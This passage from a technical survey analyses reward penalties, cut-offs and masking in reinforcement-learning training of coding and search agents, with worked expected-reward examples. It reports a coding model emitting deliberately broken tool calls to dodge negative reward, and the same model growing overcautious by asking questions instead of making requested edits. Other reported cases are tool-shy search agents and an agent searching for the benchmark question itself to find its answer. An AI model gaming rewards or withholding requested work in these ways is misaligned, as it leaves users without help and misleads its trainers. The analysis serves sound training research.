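Another of their filters does remove some of the agent's own mistakes. The model may write the same turn more than once because the server repeats a request, or because the agent product rejects a malformed call and asks again. The trainer keeps only the version that led to further progress. This sensibly ignores server problems, but it means the agent never receives a negative advantage for the malformed call. The trainer also discards rollouts with unusually many of these restarts, which they say usually come from repeated or failed generation. Golubev and colleagues'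 warning about missing examples of loops applies here too. Training remained stable for 200 to 400 steps, but Song, Bai and colleagues did not test these safeguards separately.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured some effects of faults outside the agent while training a 122-billion-parameter model to complete tasks on the Linux command line. Because the model's input has limited space, the software sometimes replaces older history with a summary. In one training run, a wrong setting made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, and the agent kept only a short fragment of its history. It then repeated earlier work. The average rollout grew from 22 to 30 steps, and more rollouts reached the time limit.

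The agent repeated work in these long rollouts because it could not remember what it had done, though this looked like inefficient behaviour. Yang and colleagues point out that a length penalty would not have restored the missing history. Under the break-even rule, the penalty would have made every attempt less worthwhile without helping the agent avoid the repeated work.

Faults also affect tests after training. The trained agent failed three of the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark because of sandbox errors. Those tasks account for more than three percentage points of the score, about as much as Golubev and colleagues gained on SWE-bench Verified from their second stage of training.

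Giving each part of the system its own time limit is one way to separate the causes of timeouts. Yang and colleagues allow the agent 3,600 seconds, the program that checks its work 900 seconds and the remote sandbox 5,400 seconds in total. A slow check therefore cannot use up the agent's time, and the limit that runs out shows where the delay occurred, but not whether the agent chose a slow command or the machine was overloaded. Rerunning the command on an idle machine would help distinguish the two, but it takes more computing power and is unsafe if the first run did something that should not be repeated, such as issuing a refund.

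### Rollouts cancelled for being slow

Yang and colleagues also cut off rollouts that have not reached any limit of their own. To avoid waiting for the slowest rollouts, the trainer starts about 560, uses the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one training step, it cancelled 48 of 561. Cancelled rollouts are excluded from the update, as with masking, but the cut-off depends on how fast the other rollouts finish.

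Cancelling rollouts favours quick tasks, because the cancelled ones come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. Many of the trained agent's remaining failures are on long tasks that time out. In six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent took between 164 and 473 steps before running out of time. Cancelling may have contributed to these failures by removing practice on long tasks, but long tasks are also harder.

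Group methods make it harder to cancel rollouts. GRPO has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group or lose part of the comparison. Yang and colleagues use PPO with one rollout per task, so they can cancel any rollout without affecting the others.

In their main run, which had no length penalty, the average number of steps in training doubled from about 10 to 21 before levelling off. They report that with an additive length penalty, the number of steps instead grew past 50 with no sign of stopping, the opposite of the penalty's intended effect. They had first seen runaway growth in experiments with a smaller model, so the difference may be due to the model rather than the penalty.

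### Limits the agent cannot see

A coding agent with one step left should submit its repair, while an agent with 50 steps left should test it first. If the agent does not know the limit, it cannot tell these situations apart. Running a test then sometimes leads to success and sometimes to a cut-off, and the agent cannot detect why. In PPO, the network that predicts future reward learns an average of the two outcomes, which is wrong in both situations.

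*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) recommends telling the agent how much time remains if the limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only to speed up training, the paper recommends treating the cut-off as an interruption and adding an estimate of the reward the agent would still have earned. PPO's value network can supply this estimate. GRPO and RLOO have no such network, so a trainer using them has to handle cut-off runs another way, such as giving them zero reward, masking them from the loss or automatically submitting the agent's work.

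After every step, Song, Huang and colleagues tell their agent how many steps it has taken and how many remain. They cite earlier evidence that this helps agents plan, but did not test its effect in their own training. The message covers only steps, so the agent gets no warning when it is close to the 5,400-second time limit. On a slow machine, an attempt can run out of time while the message still shows dozens of steps left.

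A language model can also count its earlier steps if they are all in its history, but not if the software summarises or deletes them. Even an exact count is of little use if the model doesn't know the limit. The system prompt that Golubev and colleagues published does not mention a step limit, and the line displayed after each command shows only the current folder and file. When they raised the limit from 40 to 80 steps, the reward for a correct repair after 25 steps rose from 0.50 to 0.79. The agent could learn about this change only through later training updates.

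## A coding assistant that learned to break its own tool calls

Golubev and colleagues warned that an agent can't learn to avoid failures that its trainer throws away. Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor, saw this happen in a product that people were already using. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), a post from March by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two side effects of training its coding model, Composer. The model began to write broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, and at another point it asked questions instead of editing code. (The editor is now named Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports.)

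### Training on live use

Coding agents usually train in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues argue that a simulation can copy a computer quite closely but not the person using it, so they also train Composer on real requests. Their software records how users respond to the model's work and turns the responses into rewards.

Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. The trainer calculates rewards, updates the model's weights and runs the new version through Cursor's benchmarks. If the results are not much worse, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day, and nearly all the training data comes from the version being updated.

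### Why a discarded call can beat an attempt

At first, the trainer discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid negative rewards by making an invalid one.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. An attempt then earns an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call leads to no update, which has the same effect as a reward of 0 if the trainer subtracts no baseline. The table compares attempting the task with breaking the call at three levels of difficulty.

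| Chance of success | Attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

With these rewards, a discarded call has a higher expected reward than an attempt only on tasks with less than an even chance of success. This matches the post's description of broken calls appearing on tasks Composer was likely to fail.

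Broken calls can become more common even though no update rewards them. For example, a softmax policy might either attempt the 20% task or break its call, and start by breaking it 1% of the time. Attempts have an average advantage of −0.6, so the average update makes them less likely, and the lost probability can only go to broken calls. With a step size of 1, broken calls reach 10% after about 80 updates and 50% about 12 updates later.

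The drift speeds up because, as in the earlier softmax example, alternatives gain in proportion to their current probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same rule for the tokens of a language model. A broken call is rare at first, so it gains little, and a team that checks only the overall rate might see almost nothing for most of the run.

A real model has many ways to attempt a task, and making one less likely initially makes the others more likely too. But if all of them fail more often than they succeed, the updates make each one less likely in turn, while no update directly lowers the probability of the broken call.

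Action masks can cause a similar drift. Lassoued and colleagues point out that a masked action receives almost no gradient, so training discourages a valid action with a negative advantage more than an invalid one. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (2026) trains a policy to route traffic through optical networks. It describes how a policy updated without its mask can put less and less probability on valid actions until training becomes unstable. The paper's remedy includes an extra loss that grows as this probability shrinks.

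The size of the effect depends on the baseline, which Jackson and colleagues do not specify. If the trainer subtracted the average reward of attempts at the same task, −0.6 in the example, the average advantage would be zero and the drift would disappear. GRPO and RLOO estimate this average from several rollouts of one task, but a user normally gets only one answer to a request. If the trainer instead subtracted an average over all requests, say +0.2, the average advantage on the hard task would be −0.8 and the drift would be faster. The episode suggests that Cursor's baseline did not fully adjust for the difficulty of each request.

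Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "deliberately emitted a broken tool call" in these cases. But repeated training updates can produce this habit without the model intending it or reasoning about rewards. The post includes no examples of the model's reasoning that could show whether it was deliberate.

They also argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training, because users who don't get what they need will complain. That safeguard failed here because the trainer discarded the broken calls before a complaint could affect the reward.

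### Counting broken calls as failures

Cursor solved this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, the same as a failed attempt, any attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward than a broken call. In the two-choice example, the share of broken calls falls from 50% to 10% in about 16 updates.

A small format penalty can teach a model correct syntax, but here the penalty must also be large enough that a broken call scores no better than a failed attempt. If a broken call earned only −0.3, it would still score better on average than an attempt at any task with less than a 35% chance of success. Cursor has not published the size of its penalty or the rate of broken calls before and after the change, and it reports no comparison run that separates the effect of this fix from that of other changes made at the time.

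The post does not define how much of a conversation counts as one example. If an example is a single turn, the penalty falls only on the broken call. If it covers everything the model did in response to a request, one accidental mistake could turn an otherwise useful answer into a negative example.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a search agent trained with GRPO. At first, when the agent wrote a tool call in invalid JSON, the software returned the error message and let the agent continue. This worked reasonably well for a model with 8 billion parameters, but a 4-billion-parameter model began to produce many malformed calls after about 40 training steps, which crashed the training. The developers then ended any rollout with a malformed call immediately and gave it a reward of −0.2, while a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.

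The paper does not explain the collapse, but discarding failed rollouts may have contributed. The trainer masked rollouts that exceeded the eight-turn limit, so a rollout that used all its turns on malformed calls could have been excluded from the update. However, the paper does not specify whether the mask was already in place when the collapse occurred.

### Questions instead of edits

In the second episode, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which is valid and often useful behaviour. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes.

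Suppose an edit that the user accepts earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth −0.2 on average, so asking a question looks better. If the answer raises the chance to 70%, asking was right, because the next edit is worth +0.4. But if the chance stays at 40%, asking again still scores better than editing, no matter how many questions the assistant has already asked.

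Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in their reward function, "the incentive never reverses". They don't describe the quirk, but a reward of 0 for every question would have this effect. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, three questions would lose more than the average risky edit, so the model would eventually do better by making the edit. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but doesn't say whether it penalised questions, rewarded edits or did something else.

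Cursor directly reports that a reward made a model overly cautious while it was serving real users, whereas the collapses in the maze and the strategy game involved small networks trained from scratch. Cursor's team could inspect both the reward function and the editing rate, so its diagnosis has more support than a guess based on task success alone. But it is still a developer's own account of one system. Cursor shows the editing rate only as a chart and does not report how many of the missing edits users would have accepted, so the harm to users is unknown. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without the private conversations and the reward function.

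Cursor had earlier used a reward of zero for inaction on purpose. Its Tab feature suggests the next change while a programmer types, and a bad suggestion is a distraction. In a simplified example from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. With a chance $p$ of acceptance, showing the suggestion is worth

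$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should show it only if $p$ is above 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing fewer bad ones. By that measure, Tab had become more selective without becoming overly cautious. Tab's suggestions interrupt users, so it is often acceptable for it to make none, but Composer needs to make the edit when a user has asked for a clear change.

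Cursor has not published figures that would allow the same calculation for Composer. In a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. If the first figure measures the share of edits that stayed, skipping the riskiest edits could also raise it. Replying with a short question might also reduce response time. Without the number of edits, these results can't rule out excessive caution.

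### Errors and effort in Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model in simulated coding sessions rather than on live use. The reward depends mainly on the quality of the solution, with smaller rewards and penalties for coding style, communication and tool use. For example, the model loses reward if it creates a to-do list and leaves items unfinished.

Cursor also makes some tools check a call's arguments more strictly in training than in the product, to make the model more precise. This changes which calls the environment accepts, but a rejected call does not necessarily lower the reward directly.

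Cursor does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because doing so would magnify small differences between equally correct rollouts. It also trains on rollouts that exceed the maximum length, because masking them brought no benefit in small experiments. Such rollouts are uncommon, since the model can summarise its history and continue.

The penalty for effort rises with the amount of work, but each additional unit adds less than the one before:

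$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of the number of tool calls, the number of turns, the number of tokens that tools return, and the number of tokens the model writes while reasoning, calling tools and giving its final answer. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Cursor does not publish the weights or the values of $k$ and $q$.

With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the penalty before scaling is $2(\sqrt{1+x}-1)$. It rises by 2 when effort increases from 3 to 8 units, and by the same amount when effort increases from 99 to 120. An agent therefore loses noticeable reward for extra checks on an easy task, but much less for one more test in a long repair. Cursor says that such penalties taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

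Like Golubev and colleagues' step penalty, the formula does not account for how long a tool call takes. The report does not specify whether failed rollouts receive the penalty. If they do, the model has some incentive to give up early on tasks it cannot solve.

Cursor watched for unwanted habits during training and occasionally added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments. It also started using only the terminal, which narrowed its exploration in a way that might not show up in a count of failed calls. The report does not link either habit to a particular penalty.

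Both the average score and the best score among several attempts at the same task rose during training, which suggests that the model learned to solve new tasks as well as becoming more consistent on those it could already solve. On Cursor's own benchmark of coding tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. These results reflect the whole training process, including further training on code before reinforcement learning, so they do not show what the penalties contributed.

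One test covers ambiguous requests, and another covers questions that the model should answer without editing code. The second test catches unwanted edits, but a model that never edited anything could pass it. Detecting the over-caution seen in live training also requires giving the model clear requests for a change and counting how often it edits the code.

For the next version, Cursor added a different way to correct mistakes confined to a single turn. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a call to a tool that does not exist. One such error among hundreds of calls hardly changes the reward for the whole rollout, so the trainer inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's token probabilities with the hint. It then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these, for that turn only.

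The hint directs the model towards tools that exist, whereas a penalty can make the model more likely to give up. Cursor used this method alongside ordinary reinforcement learning and did not publish a comparison with reinforcement learning alone.

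## Search agents and the price of a call

A call to a nonexistent tool is clearly a mistake, so Cursor's trainer could correct it immediately. A web search is harder to judge because the same call can be wasteful if the agent already knows the answer and essential if it doesn't. Some designers avoid having to judge by penalizing every call.

### A discount on every answer that used a tool

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, tested such a charge on an agent that answers questions about images. The agent can search the web by text or look up similar images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 6,500 questions. In one version, which copies the reward of an earlier agent called MMSearch-R1, a correct answer earns a tenth less if the agent used any tool:

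$$R = 0.9\,r\,(1 - 0.1\,u) + 0.1\,f$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer, $u$ is 1 if the agent called a tool at least once, and $f$ is 1 for correct formatting. A correctly formatted answer scores 1.00 if it is right and the agent called no tools, 0.91 if it is right and the agent called at least one, and 0.10 if it is wrong.

A control agent had the same reward without the discount. The "search rate" in the table is the share of questions on which the agent called at least one tool.

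| Benchmark | Search rate, discount | Search rate, control | Accuracy, discount | Accuracy, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 83.4% | 99.9% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| InfoSeek | 83.2% | 100% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| SimpleVQA | 63.4% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| LiveVQA | 88.4% | 100% | 29.1% | 32.3% |
| MMSearch | 91.2% | 100% | 48.2% | 58.5% |

The agent with the discount searched less and scored lower on all five benchmarks. Yan and colleagues call its policy "tool-shy". It still searched on most questions, and some of the searches it skipped were probably unnecessary. On SimpleVQA, it skipped the tools on more than a third of the questions but scored less than four percentage points lower.

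Missed searches can explain only part of the agent's accuracy loss on MMSearch. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 points, while the share of questions on which it searched fell by 8.8 points. Even if every skipped search would have corrected a wrong answer, about 1.5 points would remain unexplained. MMSearch has only 171 questions, so chance may account for some of this. Another agent, which earned a bonus for any tool call, searched on every MMSearch question and still scored only 46.8%.

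Yan and colleagues consider the discount contradictory because it lowers the reward for searching even when the question requires a search. But a wrong answer without a search earns far less than a correct answer with one. If a search leads to a correct answer with probability $p$ and a direct answer is correct with probability $p_0$, searching has the higher expected reward whenever $0.9p > p_0$. An agent that is right 45% of the time without a tool should search if searching raises its accuracy above 50%. A failed search carries no penalty, so the discount should never deter an agent that has no chance of guessing the answer.

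GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts this calculation, as it did in the batch of 100 hard tasks. Suppose seven of eight rollouts search and always answer correctly, while the eighth answers directly. The direct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so training favours direct answers once they are right more than half the time, although by expected reward the threshold should be 90%.

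The full *ProMMSearchAgent* method replaces the discount with a reward for correctly deciding whether to search. Before training, the model answers each question eight times without tools. A question counts as needing a search if all eight answers are wrong. During training, the agent receives an extra 0.2 for searching on those questions and for answering the others directly. This agent averaged 52.8% over the five benchmarks, against 52.6% for the control and 47.7% for the agent with the discount. Its main advantage over the control was fewer searches, with search rates between 75% and 97%.

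### Penalties early in training

A discount that does not depend on the number of calls is mild. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tested a fixed penalty on search calls, using an agent that answers factual questions from Wikipedia. The number of searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of an agent trained only on correct answers, and training collapsed at around step 250. The comparison agent had no penalty and did not collapse, which is fairly direct evidence that a fixed penalty per search can do serious harm.

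Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that strong penalties early in training can discourage an agent from trying its tools, so that it settles on avoiding them before it learns when they help. They make this argument while discussing an earlier method, and none of their experiments tests it.

Their measurements concern a different kind of penalty, which grows as the agent gets better at a question. If $d$ is the share of a question's rollouts that fail, a rollout with $c$ tool calls has its reward multiplied by

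$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c - c_{\min})}$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rollouts without tools keep their full reward, and the trainer makes sure that at least two of the sixteen rollouts are of this kind. Take a correct rollout with two calls more than the minimum and $\beta = 1$. If only two of the sixteen rollouts succeed, it keeps 89% of its reward. If fourteen succeed, it keeps 24%.

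When Chen and colleagues varied $\beta$, a moderate penalty improved final accuracy and a very strong one reduced it. The strength made little difference during roughly the first 25 training steps. This similarity neither contradicts nor supports their argument, because the formula weakens the penalty while the agent still fails often, so no agent in the comparison faced a strong penalty early on.

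They also trained an agent without the penalty, and it scored lower. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it made 3.49 calls per question, compared with 1.99 for the agent trained with the penalty. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 51.2 instead of 54.1. On a set of mathematics problems, the number of calls hardly changed, and accuracy was 87.6% instead of 90.0%.

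A badly formatted output receives a reward of −1, and the multiplier shrinks this too. Taken literally, the formula has the odd effect of penalizing such an output less when the agent has made more unnecessary calls.

An experiment in *SAAS* does test the effect of timing. Tang and colleagues normally reward only correct answers until performance stops improving, then add a penalty for surplus searches. When they applied the penalty from the start, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, while searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95 per question. Because the agent still searched nearly as often, its lower accuracy suggests that it had not learned to search well. The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model and a selective penalty rather than a flat one.

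### Tool use can fall without a penalty

Without a penalty for tool calls, Yan and colleagues' control agent ended up using tools on nearly every question. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) saw the opposite under similar conditions in *Diversity Over Frequency*. They started from Mini-o3, an existing agent trained to zoom in on parts of an image, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. They based the reward only on the answer and masked rollouts that exceeded the turn limit. Even so, the share of rollouts with a tool call fell from about 20% to 2% within 80 training steps, while accuracy rose.

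They then changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training | Rollouts with a tool call at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tools banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used a tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

An agent that had access to the tool but stopped using it scored slightly higher than one that never had it. Forcing the agent to keep using the tool added less than a point. Kim and colleagues infer that the tool helps the agent learn things in training that it can later do without the tool. The best result came from a bonus for policy entropy, which helped only when the tool was available. The 62.9% is the highest score that agent reached during training, so it may slightly overstate how well the method works.

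The experiment also showed that an agent can make more calls without exploring more widely. With the tool bonus, the agent zoomed in about three times as often as under ordinary training, but the regions it chose for a given question overlapped just as much. With the entropy bonus, they overlapped less.

Kim and colleagues suspect that training favours direct answers because they take fewer steps, but they have not shown that this is the cause. A tight limit on context length can reduce tool use. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained search agents with a reward that included a bonus for tool calls. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the number of calls rose and then levelled off. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, rollouts kept reaching the limit, and the number of calls fell sharply despite the bonus. The agent trained with the shorter limit gave a valid answer in only 67% of attempts,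 compared with 99.9% for the agent with the longer limit.

An agent's call rate can therefore fall because of a penalty, a cut-off or a tool that adds little to the task. Identifying the cause requires a comparison run that differs only in the penalty.

### Charging only for surplus searches

*SAAS* tries to work out how many searches a question needs and charges only for the rest. For each question, the trainer draws four rollouts with search switched off and four with search available, and then sorts the question into one of three classes:

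- If at least two of the rollouts without search are correct, the question needs no search, and every search counts as surplus.
- If none of them is correct but at least one rollout with search is, the question needs a search. Only searches beyond the shortest successful run count as surplus.
- In all other cases the trainer cannot tell, and there is no penalty.

If a rollout makes $N$ searches and the shortest successful run made $N_{\min}$, the penalty on a question that needs a search is

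$$0.05 \times \max(0,\; N - N_{\min})$$

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers. Suppose the four rollouts with search end like this:

| Answer | Searches | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 | +1.10 |
| Correct | 3 | 0.90 | +0.89 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The wrong answer after five searches scores the same as the wrong answer after none, so an agent gains nothing by giving up early. Under a flat penalty of 0.05 per search, the agent that searched five times would have scored lowest.

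However, the shortest successful run may succeed by luck. If one of the four rollouts guesses the answer correctly without searching, $N_{\min}$ is zero, and the trainer penalizes the other correct rollouts for searches they needed. The penalty also matters more once every rollout succeeds, because GRPO then magnifies the effect of even one surplus search.

Tang and colleagues compared *SAAS* with ordinary GRPO on three models. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

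| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, *SAAS* | Searches, GRPO | Searches, *SAAS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

*SAAS* removed 43% to 67% of searches and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell mostly on questions that require several facts. On TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough, accuracy stayed at 74% as searches per question dropped from 2.26 to 0.56. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6% as searches dropped from 3.02 to 0.96. An average of less than one search looks too low for questions that require several facts, so even this selective penalty seems to have made the agent somewhat too reluctant to search.

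The comparison nearly isolates the penalty's effect, but *SAAS* also trains on rollouts without search, which may itself teach the model to answer from memory. During training, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Labels fixed before training, like those in *ProMMSearchAgent*, go out of date as this happens. When Tang and colleagues fixed their labels in advance, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%.

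*LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner ablation. During training, it records the fewest calls the agent has needed to answer each question correctly. A correct answer earns up to 0.5 for efficiency, and this bonus shrinks by about half with each call above the record. Wrong answers earn nothing for efficiency, however few calls they took. The method also adds a worked example and written advice to the prompt during training. A language model writes the advice by comparing good attempts with bad ones.

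Lan and colleagues removed the penalty both with and without these aids, and tested the agents on HotpotQA:

| Training prompt | F1, penalty | F1, no penalty | Calls, penalty | Calls, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With advice and example | 54.1 | 54.5 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| Without them | 49.3 | 51.3 | 1.03 | 2.16 |

The penalty cut calls by a fifth with almost no drop in performance when the aids were in place. Without them, it cut calls by half, but F1 fell by two points and the share of answers that a language model graded as correct fell from 63.1% to 58.1%. The same penalty can therefore do almost no harm or make an agent too cautious, depending on what else guides its searches.

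A second model can also be used to identify unnecessary calls. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent on factual and mathematical questions and attached an irrelevant tag, such as a fake web-index number, to every factual question. The agent learned to search in response to the tag. On grade-school mathematics problems, it searched in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it.

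They then had a small language model judge each call and subtracted 0.5 for every call it considered unnecessary. Searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Since the two agents differed only in this penalty, the experiment isolates its effect. But grade-school mathematics never requires a web search, so these results cannot show whether the agent also became less likely to make searches it needed. A judge that wrongly rejected one in five necessary searches would add an average penalty of 0.1 to each necessary search, and the break-even rule applies to that penalty as to any other.

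### Penalties that depend on failure

Tai and colleagues take the outcome into account in a different way. Their *Long-MDR* agent researches questions about images over dozens of rounds, and a language model gives its final answer a score $a$ between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; a + b - p) & \text{if the agent makes at most one call per round} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

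where $b$ is a bonus and $p$ the sum of the penalties. Each adjustment is worth 0.1:

| Behaviour | Adjustment | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Idle: fewer than three tool calls | −0.1 | failed runs only |
| Cap: a turn of reasoning uses up its token limit without a call or a correct answer | −0.1 | failed runs only |
| Loop: stock phrases that indicate stalled reasoning | −0.1 | failed runs only |
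| Repeat: the same search again, or one with nearly the same words | −0.1 | all runs |
| Fully correct without a forced instruction to use a tool | +0.1 | successful runs only |

The repeat rule resembles the loop detectors used in household tasks, but it compares the agent's queries, not the results they return.

Suppose two runs each make a search, repeat it, and then answer. One answer is fully correct and needed no forced instruction. The other is partly right, scores 0.4 and counts as a failure.

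| | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Bonus | +0.1 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | −0.1 |
| Repeat | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The successful run isn't penalized for stopping after two searches, because it had found the answer, but the failed run loses 0.1 for doing the same. Most penalties on calls increase the incentive to give up, whereas the idle rule reduces it.

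Because the reward has a floor at zero, the idle, cap and loop rules can change it only when a failed answer earns partial credit. A failed answer with no credit gets zero with or without the penalties. The floor also helps when every rollout of a task earns no credit, because the rewards are then equal and training cannot favour the rollouts that did the least. Tai and colleagues added the floor for another reason. A run that makes two calls in one round earns exactly zero, and without the floor it could outscore a run that follows the rules.

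The repeat penalty is also small for a long run, because it stays at 0.1 however often the agent repeats itself. The paper prints a 75-round training run in which the agent had to find out how many life rings hang beside a hotel pool. It made 35 text searches and 21 image searches, many of them slight rewordings, and gave the correct answer. Such a run earns at least 0.9 even with the deduction. In several rounds the agent also searched for the benchmark question itself and visited public pages hoping to find the answer there, which none of the penalties covers.

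Tai and colleagues varied the teacher's guidance, the step limit and the entropy bonus, but kept the same reward rules, including the penalties, throughout. The effect of the penalties is therefore unknown.

### A bonus for search effort

*LEXIHORIZON* rewards searching instead of charging for it. Nong and colleagues designed it for search engines that are sensitive to wording, where an agent may have to try many names and phrasings before the right page appears. A language model grades the answer $y$ as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the agent earns $0.9y$ for it. For $N$ tool calls, it also earns a bonus of

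$$\min(0.005N,\; 0.15) \times 0.9y$$

The bonus stops growing at 30 calls and is zero if the answer gets no credit. A fully correct answer gets a reward of 0.92 after 5 calls and 1.04 after 30, while an answer with no credit gets zero even after 60. An agent therefore cannot collect the bonus by searching aimlessly, as it could if every call added to the reward regardless of the answer.

The agent can still collect the bonus by searching more than it needs to. Nong and colleagues divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so on an easy question the bonus alone may determine the advantages. If sixteen rollouts all answer correctly, fifteen with 5 calls and one with 30, the one with 30 gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas under *SAAS* it would have received −3.87.

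The agent also loses 0.1 for an invalid tool call, 0.1 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.2 for reasoning it never closes, and 0.05 for each repetition in its text, up to 0.5. Unlike most of the penalties in *Long-MDR*, these apply to both failed and successful runs.

The trained 9-billion-parameter model beat its starting model on three search benchmarks, for example by 59.8% to 51.1% on XBench. The share of failed tool calls fell from 12.8% to 2.0%. Nong and colleagues ran ablations on the context limit, on removing old search results from the context, and on restarting very long attempts, but not on the bonus or the deductions. The drop in failed calls could therefore come from the penalty for invalid calls or from the rest of training. The agent averaged 54.9 calls per question at test time. The bonus does not directly reward making more than 30, so something else must account for many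 of these calls.

The restarts deal with waste without a penalty. When an attempt exceeds about 33,000 tokens of the agent's own text, the software discards it and restarts the agent with only the question, up to three times. Training uses only the final attempt. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on one benchmark, fell by 2.3 on another and did not change on the third. The agent trained this way wrote fewer extremely long responses even when the software no longer restarted it. This is somewhat surprising, because Golubev and colleagues warned that an agent can't learn to avoid failures that are discarded from its training.

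### Raising the step limit in stages

A weak agent with a generous limit on rounds of tool calls can spend dozens of them on a search that went wrong at the start. Tai and colleagues began with a low limit and raised it as the agent improved, instead of penalizing those rounds. The limit was 25 rounds for the first 5 training steps, 50 for the next 10 and 75 for the last 10.

The agent's average number of tool calls per run rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five, while its scores improved on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of hard image-based research questions. Runs with wrong answers used more calls than runs with correct ones throughout training. A fixed penalty per call would therefore have penalized failed runs most, and these are also the runs most likely to involve hard questions.

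For comparison, Tai and colleagues trained an agent with a limit of 75 rounds from the start. Its scores were at first close to those of an agent limited to 25 rounds, but then declined. The researchers take this decline as a reason to begin with a lower limit.

The decline may have another cause. The comparison agent and the agent with the 25-round limit both learned partly by imitating a stronger model. This guidance stopped after five steps in the main run but lasted ten for the agent with the 25-round limit, whose scores also declined with further training. The comparison with a fixed limit therefore supports the claim that a weak agent gains little from a high limit, but not the claim that a high limit harms it. A fairer test would repeat the main run with the limit fixed at 75 and everything else unchanged.

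The low limit saved a little time. Collecting rollouts took an average of 14.8 minutes per training step in the first five steps and 25.3 minutes afterwards. If the first five steps would otherwise have taken as long as the later ones, the limit saved about 52 minutes in a run that spent nearly ten hours collecting rollouts.
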